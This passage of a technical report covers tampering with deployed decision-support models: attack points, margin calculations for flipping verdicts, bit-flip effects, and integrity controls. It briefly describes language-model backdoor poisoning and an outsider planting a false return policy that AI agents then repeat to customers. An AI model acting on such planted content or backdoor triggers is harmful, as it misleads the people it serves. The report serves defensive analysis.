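# Tampering with the Inputs and Parameters of Deployed Decision-Support Models: How Verdicts Shift and Which Integrity Controls Help

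## How a decision-support model reaches a verdict and where it can be altered

A decision-support model is a trained statistical model whose output a person or another program uses to decide a case. Radiologists use such models to flag suspicious scans, lenders to approve or decline applications, and security teams to identify phishing pages. According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 medical devices that contain machine learning by December 2024, and about three quarters of them analyse radiological images.

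The behaviour of these models depends mostly on stored numbers. A loan model reaches its decision through arithmetic on the applicant's data and on thousands or millions of learned values, so no single line of code declines an applicant. Inspecting the learned values does not help much in explaining a decision either, because, as Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) point out in *TamperNN*, a weight has no readable meaning, unlike source code. An attacker who can change the data or the learned values can therefore change the decision without changing the code.

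### One case from record to verdict

When a patient with diabetes comes to a clinic for an eye check, a camera photographs the back of the eye. The clinic's software stores the photograph with the patient's name, the date and a few clinical details in a case record, which is the stored data about one case. IDx-DR, an FDA-authorised device for detecting diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina that can cause blindness), uses photographs of this kind from a particular camera, the Topcon NW200.

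Software then prepares the photograph. It might crop the black border, even out the brightness and shrink the image to the size that the network accepts. A neural network multiplies the resulting grid of numbers by its weights, the values that it acquired in training, adds constants called biases, and repeats the operation through many layers until only a few summary numbers remain. The last layer combines these into one. With invented figures, two summary numbers of 0.9 and 0.5, weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and a bias of −1.1, the sum is

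1.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.38

and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns 0.38 into a score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clinic has set its decision threshold at 0.50. The score lies above it, so the verdict is "refer", and a clinician who agrees sends the patient to an eye specialist.

Suppose someone replaces the photograph with one of a healthier eye, whose summary numbers are 0.3 and 0.2. The score drops to 0.36 and the verdict becomes "do not refer". Changing the bias from −1.1 to −1.5 produces the same verdict for the original photograph, because its score falls to just under 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.60 also produces that verdict, without any change to the photograph, weights or score. The swapped photograph gives one patient the wrong verdict, while the altered bias lowers the score of everyone the clinic screens, and the altered threshold prevents the referral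 of every patient who scores between 0.50 and 0.60. The size of the change needed to alter a verdict depends on the margin, which is the distance between a case's score and the point at which its verdict changes.

The model's parameters are its weights, biases and threshold. The files that hold these parameters, along with the configuration and preprocessing settings, make up the model artefact. An organisation that approves a model for use is in effect approving a specific set of these files.

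Some systems lack the obvious safeguard of a clinician who reviews the verdict. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood glucose system in which a meter takes a reading every five minutes or so and sends it to a phone, the phone passes it to a model in the cloud, and the model predicts an insulin dose. The phone then either displays the dose for the patient to inject or forwards it to an automatic pump, in which case nobody reviews it. Other systems send people only the doubtful cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites a commercial phishing detector that passes the pages it marks as uncertain to human analysts. In such a system, a falsified case with a confident score would never reach an analyst.

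### Tampering, evasion and poisoning

Tampering is an unauthorised change to data or parameters after an organisation has approved the model for use. For example, an attacker could intercept the Bluetooth link between the glucose meter and the phone and alter the reading in transit. Hallajiyan and colleagues list this among the attacks already documented in the security literature.

In evasion, by contrast, a person who is entitled to submit an input crafts it so that the model errs. US federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me in a $2.5 million unemployment-fraud scheme. He submitted his pictures through the ordinary channel, and no stored record changed afterwards.

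Training-data poisoning happens earlier still, when someone corrupts the material a model learns from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A poisoned model has the weights its developer meant to ship, so a check for later changes will not detect the poisoning.

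The same false input can be tampering or evasion, depending on who falsified it. d-Nav, an FDA-authorised program that predicts insulin doses, accepts glucose values that the patient types in and values sent automatically from a linked meter. A patient who types a false value is committing evasion, or plain dishonesty. A stranger who alters the meter's value in transit is tampering, though the wrong dose may be identical. A computer can detect the stranger's change by checking the value against what the meter sent, but an integrity check won't catch the patient's false value because it arrives exactly as typed.

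Published terminology does not follow these distinctions consistently. Vassilev and colleagues place evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage, use "model poisoning" when an attacker controls the parameters, and leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional cybersecurity. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, likewise assume that protection against unauthorised access is already in place. An intruder who edits a case record in a hospital database to change the model's verdict therefore has hardly any place in either taxonomy. *Runtime conventional security threats*, from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), covers such attacks, which are ordinary break-ins with consequences specific to AI. It uses "direct runtime model poisoning" for altering the parameters of a live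 system, which is tampering in the terms above. Mitra and colleagues use "false data injection" for malicious data that reaches a model through its data-collection equipment during use.

### Where an attacker can make the change

The table below lists the points in the pipeline where an attacker could intervene, from the sensor to the running machine's memory.

| Position | Access needed | Cases affected | How long it lasts | Who might notice |
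|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or message in transit | Closeness to the sensor, or control of a phone, network link or connected device on the route | One reading, or every reading on that route | As long as the attacker keeps the position | A patient or clinician, if the value does not fit the symptoms or a second measurement |
| Case database | An account or a software flaw that allows writing to the record store | The edited records | Until someone restores them; each new run on the record repeats the error | Staff who saw the original; an administrator who reads the log of changes |
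| Reference data | Write access to the lookup store, or sometimes only the right to submit text that the system later files there | Every case that draws on the altered entry | Until someone removes the entry | The owner of the data, on comparing it with its source |
| Model file store | Write access to the registry, download site or disc, or control of the link between them | All cases, or only those with a chosen trigger | Until the operator installs a clean copy | An operator who compares the file with the publisher's |
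| Configuration | Write access to the settings file or the administration console | All cases, or for a moved threshold those that score between the old and new values | Until someone restores the setting | An auditor who holds the approved settings; a manager who sees the referral rate shift |
| Running memory | A program on the same machine, or access to its physical memory | All cases that use the damaged values | Until the software reloads the model | Hardly anyone, because the file on disc is still correct |

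Most of the published evidence concerns the sensor and the connections that carry its data. In the glucose system, Hallajiyan and colleagues identify several points where data could change: the meter and pump (both may be open to electromagnetic interference), the Bluetooth connection, the phone, and the network between phone and cloud. The chain is hard to secure because nobody designs all of it. Patients or hospital staff, who are seldom security experts, connect a model from one company to meters and cameras from several others, often after the manufacturer has finished its testing. Mitra and colleagues give the example of IDx-DR, whose camera comes with a PC running Windows 7, an operating system with known vulnerabilities.

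The same group examined 15 authorised devices by hand and judged 11 of them open to false data injection through connected equipment, with consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. The group based this judgement on known flaws in equipment that could be attached to the devices, and did not carry out the attacks. Because the 15 devices were hand-picked, the result cannot be used to estimate a rate. Lists of known flaws also contain much that is irrelevant to a given device. When Hallajiyan and colleagues built an automated tool to match vulnerabilities to five medical devices, 63.2% of what it retrieved was pertinent on average. Mitra and colleagues also cite a study of FDA adverse-event reports in which more than 80% of the events involving such devices were due to problems in acquiring data. Those reports cover missing or wrong readings from any cause, so they show where these systems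 are fragile but are little evidence of how often anyone attacks them.

As far as the public record shows, manufacturers have not looked very hard either. Mitra and colleagues found that, for over 65% of the devices, the summaries submitted to the FDA either described no security assessment method or relied on one that they considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned a security assessment.

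A false entry in the case database lasts longer than a false reading in transit, which the next reading may replace five minutes later. Anyone who runs the model on that record again will get the same wrong answer, which can look like confirmation. A false entry is also dangerous because it is easy to miss. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, cites a 2023 failure of storage integrity in which a corrupted database file forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to stop all departing flights. Everybody noticed that failure, but swapping a single patient's scan for a plausible one would cause no such disruption. Mitra and colleagues identify the server that stores a hospital's images as a possible point of entry to MammoScreen, a breast-cancer detection device, and this route is easier when the server is reachable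 from the open internet.

Reference data is stored data about things other than the case itself, which the system looks up while deciding, such as a drug list, a table of interest rates or a library of policy documents. OWASP describes a customer-support system in which several AI agents share one store of product knowledge. An outsider sends in a support request containing an invented return policy, an agent files a summary of it in the store, and other agents repeat the policy to other customers until someone finds and deletes the entry. The outsider did not break in, since anyone may send a support request. Sending the request therefore looks like evasion, but the damage is to the company's policy library, which nobody had authorised this person to change.

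An attacker can tamper with a model file before the model runs. *Sentry* (2025), a design for authenticating machine-learning files, considers tampering in transit between the publisher and a download hub or between the hub and the user, tampering on the user's own storage, and a hub that an attacker has taken over. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for brain-computer interfaces, adds that an attacker could substitute a malicious version in the registries from which deployed devices fetch updates or in the pipelines that retrain a model on each user's data. Similar tampering with conventional software has spread widely. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers compromised the process by which the company packaged its product. The altered code went to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and remained undetected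 for 14 months.

A swapped model may perform almost as well as the original, so even daily users may have little reason to suspect a change. Le Merrer and Trédan obtained a well-known face-recognition model and a version that other researchers had altered to respond to a hidden trigger. The researchers who altered it found that it lost on average only 2.35% of its accuracy on the original test data.

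There is less evidence on tampering with configuration. Mitra and colleagues briefly mention that parameters can be altered through compromised configuration files, but they concentrate on false inputs, which they consider the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. OWASP mentions a related route through the logic that feeds data to a model or handles its output. Configuration tampering deserves more attention than it gets. In many systems the threshold is stored in a settings file separate from the weights, so an operator who checks only the weights file will find nothing wrong even though the verdicts have shifted. A malicious change to a setting also looks like routine administration, because most such changes are routine.

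The last place where a model can be altered is running memory, and sources disagree about how much access a Rowhammer attack there requires. In this attack, a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits stored in neighbouring cells can flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Kiribuchi and colleagues list "access to physical memory" as the precondition and model malfunction as one result. According to the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker needs only to control an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the machine that runs the victim's model. The second reading is much more worrying for a server that several customers share. *Sentry*'s threat model stops when the weights enter the graphics processor's memory, so it does not cover damage from later memory faults, which requires separate defences.

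### General failure or one chosen verdict

Attackers also differ in what they want. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, from model subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker's interests. They write about the most advanced general-purpose systems, but the distinction also applies to a screening model in a clinic. An extortionist who wants the clinic to lose faith in its software needs only to make verdicts go wrong at random. A loan applicant with a friend in the IT department wants one approval and would prefer that other verdicts stay the same.

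Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively straightforward to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks. This is true of large errors, since a handful of old cases with known answers will expose a model that errs on half its cases. But monitoring needs known answers, and in eye screening the truth about a patient who was not referred may emerge only months later. A saboteur who lowers accuracy slightly could go unnoticed for that long. Subversion is harder to detect in principle. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a conflict of interest between a model's owner, who hopes any attack will leave visible traces, and the attacker, who tries to leave none, so the changes most worth detecting are also the smallest.

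Where an attacker tampers depends on the aim. Randomly corrupting weights in memory is imprecise, so it suits an attacker who wants the model to fail generally. An attacker who wants to change a single verdict can edit one case record, and the model will still pass every test because it hasn't changed. An attacker who wants a lasting privilege, such as approval of any application that contains a certain phrase, has to alter the model file or the reference data, which takes more work and carries a greater risk of discovery.

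### What hashes, checksums, authentication codes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. So if a weights file on disc has the same hash as the one the publisher supplied, an operator can treat the two files as identical. But the calculation uses no secret, so an attacker can compute the hash of a falsified file, and if they can also overwrite the recorded value, the comparison will succeed. Le Merrer and Trédan note that hashing also requires direct access to the weights, which a customer who queries a model over the internet does not have. A match is also no evidence that the publisher's file was sound.

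A checksum is a short value that a computer recalculates to detect changes in data. The term covers everything from simple addition to cryptographic hashes. If a glucose log uses the sum of its readings as a checksum, readings of 180 and 60 give 240, but so do 60 and 180, or 120 and 120. Practical checksums are better than this and are very good at catching a dropped byte or a failing disc, but a deliberate attacker can either choose changes that preserve the value or recalculate it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" for verifying that nobody has altered data in storage or transmission. The two are nearly interchangeable for detecting accidental changes, but a non-cryptographic checksum provides almost no evidence that someone with write access hasn't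 altered the data.

A message authentication code relies on a secret key shared by the sender and the receiver. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. If a glucose meter and a phone did this, someone without the key who altered a reading in transit could not produce the matching tag, and the phone could discard the reading. A correct tag proves that some holder of the key produced it for exactly these bytes. It does not show which holder, since the receiver could have made the same tag, so it cannot settle a dispute between them. Malicious software on the phone could also use the phone's copy of the key to produce valid tags. The tag does not prove that the message is new, so yesterday's reading would still pass the check today unless the message includes a time or a counter.

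A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. In the textbook example repeated in LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary*, Alice signs data with a private key that only she holds, and Bob verifies the signature with her public key. Because Bob cannot forge her signature, he can show a valid one to others as evidence. The NSA guidance asks organisations to sign the original version of a dataset and to have each revision signed by whoever made it. It also recommends signature standards that would withstand an attacker with a quantum computer. Signatures are reliable only if the verifier knows whose public key it is and the private key stays private. *Sentry* explicitly assumes both: its signers are secure, and a working infrastructure distributes the keys.

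A valid signature also does not show that the signed content is true. The NSA guidance quotes a caution that content credentials, signed metadata that records where a picture or document came from, do not by themselves let anyone determine whether the content is "true". If an attacker takes over a developer's packaging process, as happened at SolarWinds, the developer could sign the attacker's version. A glucose meter affected by electromagnetic interference could sign a wrong reading with a valid key.

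## How small a change flips a verdict

In the eye-screening example, lowering the bias by 0.4 removed one patient's referral, but a patient with a higher score would have kept theirs. The size of the change an attacker needs therefore depends on the case as well as the model. For a logistic model, which adds up weighted facts about a case and converts the total into a probability, anyone can calculate the required change by hand. Decision trees and neural networks require more complex methods, which often give only an estimate for large models.

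### The margin of a logistic model

A logistic model works like the last layer of the eye-screening network. From the features x of a case, the weights w and the bias b, it computes

z = w·x + b

The logistic function turns z into a probability p, and the verdict is "yes" if p is at least the threshold t. It is easier to do the comparison on the scale of z. The function logit(t) = ln(t/(1 − t)) reverses the logistic function, so the verdict is "yes" whenever z is at least logit(t). The margin is the difference:

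m = z − logit(t)

A negative margin means "no". With a threshold of 0.50, logit(t) is zero and the margin is simply z.

To flip a verdict, an attacker has to shift z by −m. Changing feature j shifts z by w_j times the change, so the feature has to change by −m/w_j. By the same reasoning, the attacker could instead change weight j by −m/x_j or the bias by −m. Any of these changes brings the case exactly to the threshold, which is enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". Turning a "yes" into a "no" takes a slightly larger change.

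Suppose a lender uses this invented model:

z = −4 + 0.8x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.6x3

Here x1 is monthly income in thousands of dollars, x2 is 1 if the applicant has missed no payments in the past year and 0 otherwise, and x3 is years in the present job. An applicant who earns $2,000, has missed no payments and started the job a year ago has x = (2, 1, 1). The score is z = −4 + 1.6 + 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.3, which is a probability of 0.43, and the lender's threshold is 0.50. The verdict is "no", with a margin of −0.3. Any one of these changes turns it into a "yes":

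| Quantity | Approved value | Value that flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $2,000 | $2,375 |
| Years in job | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight on income | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Weight on payment record | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Weight on years in job | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bias | −4 | −3.7 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | just under 0.43 |

The table does not include the payment record as a feature. The formula gives a value of 1.2 for it, but only 0 and 1 are possible, so software that rejects impossible values would block that change. The same software would accept an income of $2,375. The sizes of weights and required changes also depend on units. If the lender recorded income in dollars, the weight would be 0.0008 and the required change 375, although the applicant and the model would be the same.

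An attacker who can write to the whole model file can spread the change across several weights. Moving the three weights by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 flips the same verdict, and each moves by less than 0.15. Each weight moves in proportion to its feature, by −m·x_j divided by the sum of the squared features (4 + 1 + 1 = 6). This is the smallest change that flips the verdict, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the general version for any layer of a deep network.

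Changing the threshold has the same effect on verdicts as changing the bias. Lowering the lender's threshold to about 0.4256 approves exactly the same applicants as changing the bias to −3.7. But the altered bias raises the applicant's probability shown to staff from 0.43 to 0.50, while the altered threshold leaves it at 0.43. An auditor who compares today's scores with last month's would catch the altered bias but miss the altered threshold unless they also compared verdicts.

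The effect of a five-point threshold change also depends on the starting threshold. Going from 0.50 to 0.45 shifts every margin by 0.20, but going from 0.05 to 0.10 shifts it by 0.75. This matters in screening, where clinics often choose low thresholds because a missed illness is worse than an unnecessary referral.

### The flip rate

As at the clinic, a falsified record affects only one case, while an altered bias affects them all. Raising the lender's bias by 0.3 flips the verdict of every applicant whose score is at least −0.3 but below 0. Raising the weight on income by 0.15 affects every applicant with an income, in proportion to that income. The score of an applicant who earns $6,000 rises by 0.9, and the score of an applicant with no income doesn't change.

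The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes after tampering:

flip rate = cases with a different verdict / all cases

Le Merrer and Trédan use the same quantity, which they call the difference between two models on a set of inputs. Suppose ten applicants score −2.1, −1.4, −0.8, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.5. Raising the bias by 0.3 flips two verdicts, a flip rate of 20%. Lowering it by 0.3 flips only the verdict on the applicant at 0.2, a rate of 10%. If every applicant scored above 1 or below −1, neither change would flip any verdicts. The flip rate therefore depends on the people being judged as well as the model, so a test on one clinic's patients may not predict what happens at another. In practice an operator can only estimate the rate from a sample of cases.

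Heart medicine shows how much verdicts can shift when parameters are changed openly. US doctors use a published equation to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and consider statins, which lower cholesterol, when the risk is above a threshold. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* compares an older set of equations with a newer one called PREVENT, using patients who visited Vanderbilt primary care clinics in 2023. The mean estimated risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6% with the newer equations. Among 36,430 patients not already on statins, the number eligible fell by 78.2%. This is a percentage of the previously eligible patients, not of all patients, so it is not a flip rate. Doctors are discussing a lower threshold for the new equations because a threshold that suits one set of parameters may be badly wrong for another.

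*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* reports the equivalent of a flip rate. It applied the new equations and the guideline's new risk categories to participants in MESA, a long-running US heart study, and 29.4% of them changed category. Because 16.4% moved down and 13.1% moved up, a manager who watched only the totals would have seen a much smaller change. Someone tampering with a model could exploit this by raising one weight and lowering the bias to match, so that different people are approved but the approval rate stays steady. Only about 2% of participants moved by two or more categories, which is consistent with most of those who moved having been close to a boundary.

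### What one flipped bit does to a stored number

An attacker who corrupts memory can only flip bits, so they can't simply replace 0.8 with 0.95. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it is and on the number format.

Sixteen-bit floating point (float16) uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which is a power of two, and ten for the mantissa, which holds the digits. It represents 0.8 as roughly 1.6 × 2^(−1). The format adds 15 to every exponent before storing it, so −1 becomes 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the power of two to 2^15 and the weight to 52,416. The applicant's score rises above 100,000, and the lender will approve anyone who earns more than about eight cents a month.

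An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a shared scale. The largest weight in the lender's model is 1.5, so a natural scale is 1.5/127, or about 0.0118. The weight 0.8 is then stored as 68. Flipping its sign bit subtracts 128 and gives −60, which represents about −0.71. This is a large error, but much smaller than a change to 52,416.

| Format | Bit flipped in the income weight | New weight | New score z | Verdict |
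|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | Top exponent bit | 52,416 | about 104,830 | yes |
| float16 | Lowest exponent bit | 1.60 | 1.30 | yes |
| float16 | Sign | −0.80 | −3.50 | no |
| float16 | Second mantissa bit | 0.92 | −0.05 | no |
| 8-bit integer | Sign | −0.71 | −3.31 | no |
| 8-bit integer | Bit worth 32 | 1.18 | 0.46 | yes |
| 8-bit integer | Bit worth 16 | 0.99 | 0.09 | yes |
| 8-bit integer | Bit worth 8 | 0.90 | −0.10 | no |

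The table leaves out the bits that barely move the weight or shrink it, none of which leads to approval. In each format, exactly two bits in this weight would get the applicant a loan if flipped. Integers limit the damage to the model as a whole and protect cases with wide margins, but not cases already close to the threshold. One flip in an 8-bit weight can shift z by at most 128 × 0.0118, or about 1.5, for each unit of the feature, so an applicant who earns $2,000 and has a margin beyond 3.1 is safe from any single flip in the income weight.

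*RangeGuard* (2026) analyses bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. A sign flip there changes a number by twice its size and a mantissa flip by at most half its size, but an exponent flip can multiply it by an enormous factor. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.8 gives about 2.7 × 10^38. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes integer errors as additive and floating-point errors as multiplicative. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which injected faults into running language models, ranked quantised integers as the best at recovering, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16, so having more bits does not make a format safer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) caused such flips on a real graphics card and cut image classifiers' accuracy to about 0.1% with one flip in a top exponent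 bit.

The effect of a flip also depends on the value already in memory. *TreeFI* (2026) flipped one fixed bit in the values passing through a small image classifier and found that this severely reduced accuracy for some starting values and had almost no effect for others. The lender's model has the same property. Flipping the top exponent bit of the payment weight, 1.5, produces the float16 code for "not a number". Any comparison with that code is false, so a program that checks whether the score is at least the threshold would decline everybody. The same bit is already 1 in the bias, −4, because that number is larger in magnitude. Flipping it shrinks the bias to about −0.00006, so nearly everybody gets a loan, and an administrator looking for implausibly large weights would find none.

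Integer formats have their own weak point, the shared scale. Bacellar and colleagues note that damage to the scale, or to the zero-point (a shared offset that many formats subtract from every weight), distorts a whole layer at once. If a flip doubles the lender's scale, every weight doubles and the applicant's score rises from −0.3 to about 3.4. Random faults seldom hit these shared values. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale, they take up 40 of about eight million bits, or five in a million. Bacellar and colleagues rank such formats above floating point for this reason, but the reasoning assumes that faults strike at random, and an attacker who can choose the bit would target the scale.

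Rounding can flip a verdict without any attacker when the margin is very small. Storing the lender's weights in float16 moves the applicant's score from −0.3 to −0.3003, and storing them as 8-bit integers moves it to −0.291. An applicant within a few thousandths of the threshold could therefore get a different verdict after a routine conversion. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the rounding disturbances in a model's output scores and found that the smallest was exactly 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than in float32. These ratios follow from the number of mantissa bits. When the margin is as small as these rounding effects, a flipped verdict is poor evidence of tampering.

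### Decision trees

Many lenders use decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Suppose a tree approves anyone who earns more than $2,200 a month or has been in their job for more than 1.5 years. The applicant from before earns $2,000 and has been in the job for a year. Raising the recorded income by more than $200 turns the refusal into an approval, but a smaller increase has no effect. The change needed to flip a verdict depends on the distance to the nearest split value, and the tree's output does not shift gradually to show that a split is close.

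For a single tree, the smallest change that flips the verdict is easy to compute exactly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each leaf, or end point, of the tree as a box containing all the records that would end up there. For every leaf with a different verdict, the method computes how far each feature would have to move to enter the box and takes the largest of these distances. The answer is the smallest result across these leaves. In the lender's tree, one approving leaf requires a change of 0.2 in income and the other a change of 0.5 in the job feature, so the answer is 0.2.

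Most practical tree models add up the outputs of tens or hundreds of trees. Changing one feature may cross several splits at once, some of which raise the total while others lower it. Finding the smallest change that flips the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Chen and colleagues instead computed a distance within which no flip is possible. For a 200-tree model trained to resist altered inputs, they could guarantee the verdict on 78% of handwritten digits when every pixel might change by up to 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the earlier exact method.

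A larger change isn't always more effective. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes "glitches", tiny ranges in which a verdict flips and then flips back. It illustrates them with an admissions model that rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65. The researchers also trained a breast-cancer model on public data and found a glitch in a feature that measures dents in the outlines of cells. As the value rose slightly, the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then recovered. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this made no medical sense. The group found glitches in almost every published model it examined. Someone who tests a tree model only with large changes could therefore miss a small one that flips the verdict, even though no doctor would notice the difference.

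The parameters of a tree are its split values and the numbers at its leaves. If the lender's income split is lowered from $2,200 to $1,900, the tree approves every previously declined applicant who earns more than $1,900 and up to $2,200. In a model that sums many trees, adding −m to the number at one leaf flips the case in question. The leaf acts as a bias that applies only to the cases that reach it. *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models* (Zhao, Lao and Li, 2022) uses such edits to mark a model so that its owner can later check for tampering. The method finds inputs whose two most likely classes are nearly tied, then edits leaf values until some of those inputs switch class. The edits are so small that overall accuracy hardly suffers. An attacker could target near-ties in the same way.

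*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures exposure across a whole model by counting regions instead of cases. The model's split values divide the space of possible records into regions, and every record in a region gets the same output. A region counts as sensitive if crossing a limited number of splits in chosen features can change the output by more than a set amount. The count fell with regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, so a developer could use the count to compare candidate models. It doesn't measure how often real verdicts would flip, because many regions contain no real applicant and a single region on the boundary might contain thousands.

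### Neural networks

For a neural network, the usual shortcut is to treat the model as linear near the case. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one input or weight changes. Dividing −m by the gradient estimates the required change, just as dividing by w_j gives it exactly for the logistic model.

The estimate fails when the network bends before the verdict flips. Most networks contain units that output zero until their input passes some level. Take an invented network with one input x and one such unit:

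z = −0.5 + 0.1x + 2 × max(0, x − 3)

At x = 2 the unit is off, the score is −0.3 and the gradient is 0.1, so x would have to rise by an estimated 3 to bring the score to zero. But the unit switches on at x = 3, and the score reaches zero at about x = 3.1. The rise needed is therefore about 1.1, roughly a third of the estimate. The estimate can also be too low, when a unit that was pushing the score toward zero switches off.

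For small networks, Evans and Tanner calculate the smallest weight change exactly, one layer at a time. Their method works backwards from the desired score, so the later layers must be reversible around the case. In a five-layer network that sorts points into four classes, the smallest change that flipped one point had a size of 0.42 in the first layer and about 0.10 in either of the last two. When they searched for smaller changes by training, every change that flipped the point was larger than the calculated minimum. In a ten-layer network, allowing changes in several layers at once reduced the total size needed. In an example from Le Merrer and Trédan, shifting only the first layer's weights by 0.1 visibly moved the boundary between two classes and caused some points to be misclassified.

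For larger networks Evans and Tanner offer a floor. Any weight change that flips a verdict must have a size of at least

γ / (√2 × L)

where γ is the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival and L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. They tested this on one image and an image classifier called ResNet18, with a gap of 2.55 and an L of about 564, which gives a floor of roughly 0.003. The change they applied was pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. They had trained the model so that pruning would activate a backdoor and send images carrying a trigger to one chosen class. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed below the floor and left the verdict alone, as the theory requires. The verdict changed only at 17%, when the total change was nearly 30 times the floor. Pruning can only set weights to zero, so an attacker free to move them in any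 direction might well succeed with much less. The figure for L is also an estimate made from the gradients at that one image, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds.

The same test shows the danger of extrapolating from small changes. The gap was 2.55 after pruning 12% of the weights, 1.23 after 16%, and −2.83 after 17%. Someone who had measured only up to 12% would have concluded that pruning did nothing. Evans and Tanner apply the gradient estimate to Phi-2, a language model, where it suggests that the later layers are more sensitive than the earlier ones. They describe the estimate as a tool for finding sensitive layers and not as a formal certificate, which seems the right way to use it.

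### Recording which changes alter an outcome

Margins measure changes to a record or to parameters, but the verdict also depends on how software formats the record for the model. An applicant who earns $2,400, with the same payment record and job as before, scores 0.02 and gets a loan. If someone changes a setting so that the software rounds income to the nearest thousand, the model receives 2 instead of 2.4, the score drops to −0.3 and the verdict becomes "no". The database still has the correct income, and the weights are still the ones the lender approved.

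Raitses (2026), in *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence*, proposes recording which such choices matter. An analyst freezes the data, lists the ways of encoding it, runs the same program on each version and uses a written rule to reduce each output to a discrete decision. The resulting table, a decision-valued map, links every encoding to its outcome. For the applicant on $2,400, exact income and income rounded to the nearest $100 or $500 all give "yes", while rounding to the nearest $1,000 gives "no". In Raitses's terms, a persistence region is a connected range of settings with the same outcome, a boundary is where the outcome changes, and a fracture is a boundary that a small change is enough to cross.

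In a small demonstration, Raitses had a program find the lowest-cost route between two points in a network of 564 and varied two parameters that set the cost of each link. Doubling one from 0.5 to 1.0 left the 16-point route unchanged, but doubling the other from 0.25 to 0.5 produced a different route with 14 points. With only four runs, two of them at identical settings, we know only that the change occurs somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5. Raitses has not tried the method on a classifier, and testing every combination of settings in a real clinic or bank would take far more runs.

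Raitses's software also identifies every stored item by a SHA-256 hash of its contents, and can recompute the hashes later to check that they match. All of them matched in the one decision checked this way. The check uses the stored output and does not rerun the route finder, so it would detect a careless edit to the record but not a program altered before the run. Like any hashes stored beside the data they cover, these also do not protect against an intruder who can write to the database and recompute them.

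## Altered and swapped case records

An intruder who can write to a clinic's or lender's database can falsify a case by editing it, fabricating part of it, or swapping it for someone else's. Editing changes existing values, for example by raising an applicant's monthly income from $2,000 to $2,400. Fabrication adds content that no instrument recorded, such as a tumour drawn into a scan, or healthy tissue drawn over a real tumour. Swapping replaces the whole record with a genuine one from another person, as when someone at an eye clinic substitutes a photograph of a healthier eye.

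Each method leaves different traces. If someone raises an applicant's income but leaves the recorded debt-to-income ratio unchanged, a program that recalculates the ratio will find the contradiction. Fabricated tissue in a medical image may have the wrong texture. A swapped record contains no error of this sort because all its values correctly describe another person.

### Swapped records

Software that screens records for mistakes typically checks that each value is in the permitted range, that the values agree with each other, and that the record resembles others of its kind. If a patient's eye photograph is swapped for another patient's from the same clinic, the replacement will pass these checks, as it did when the clinic first stored it. Its resolution and noise will be right because it came from the same camera. A signature that covers only the image will also still match, because it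 doesn't link the image to a patient.

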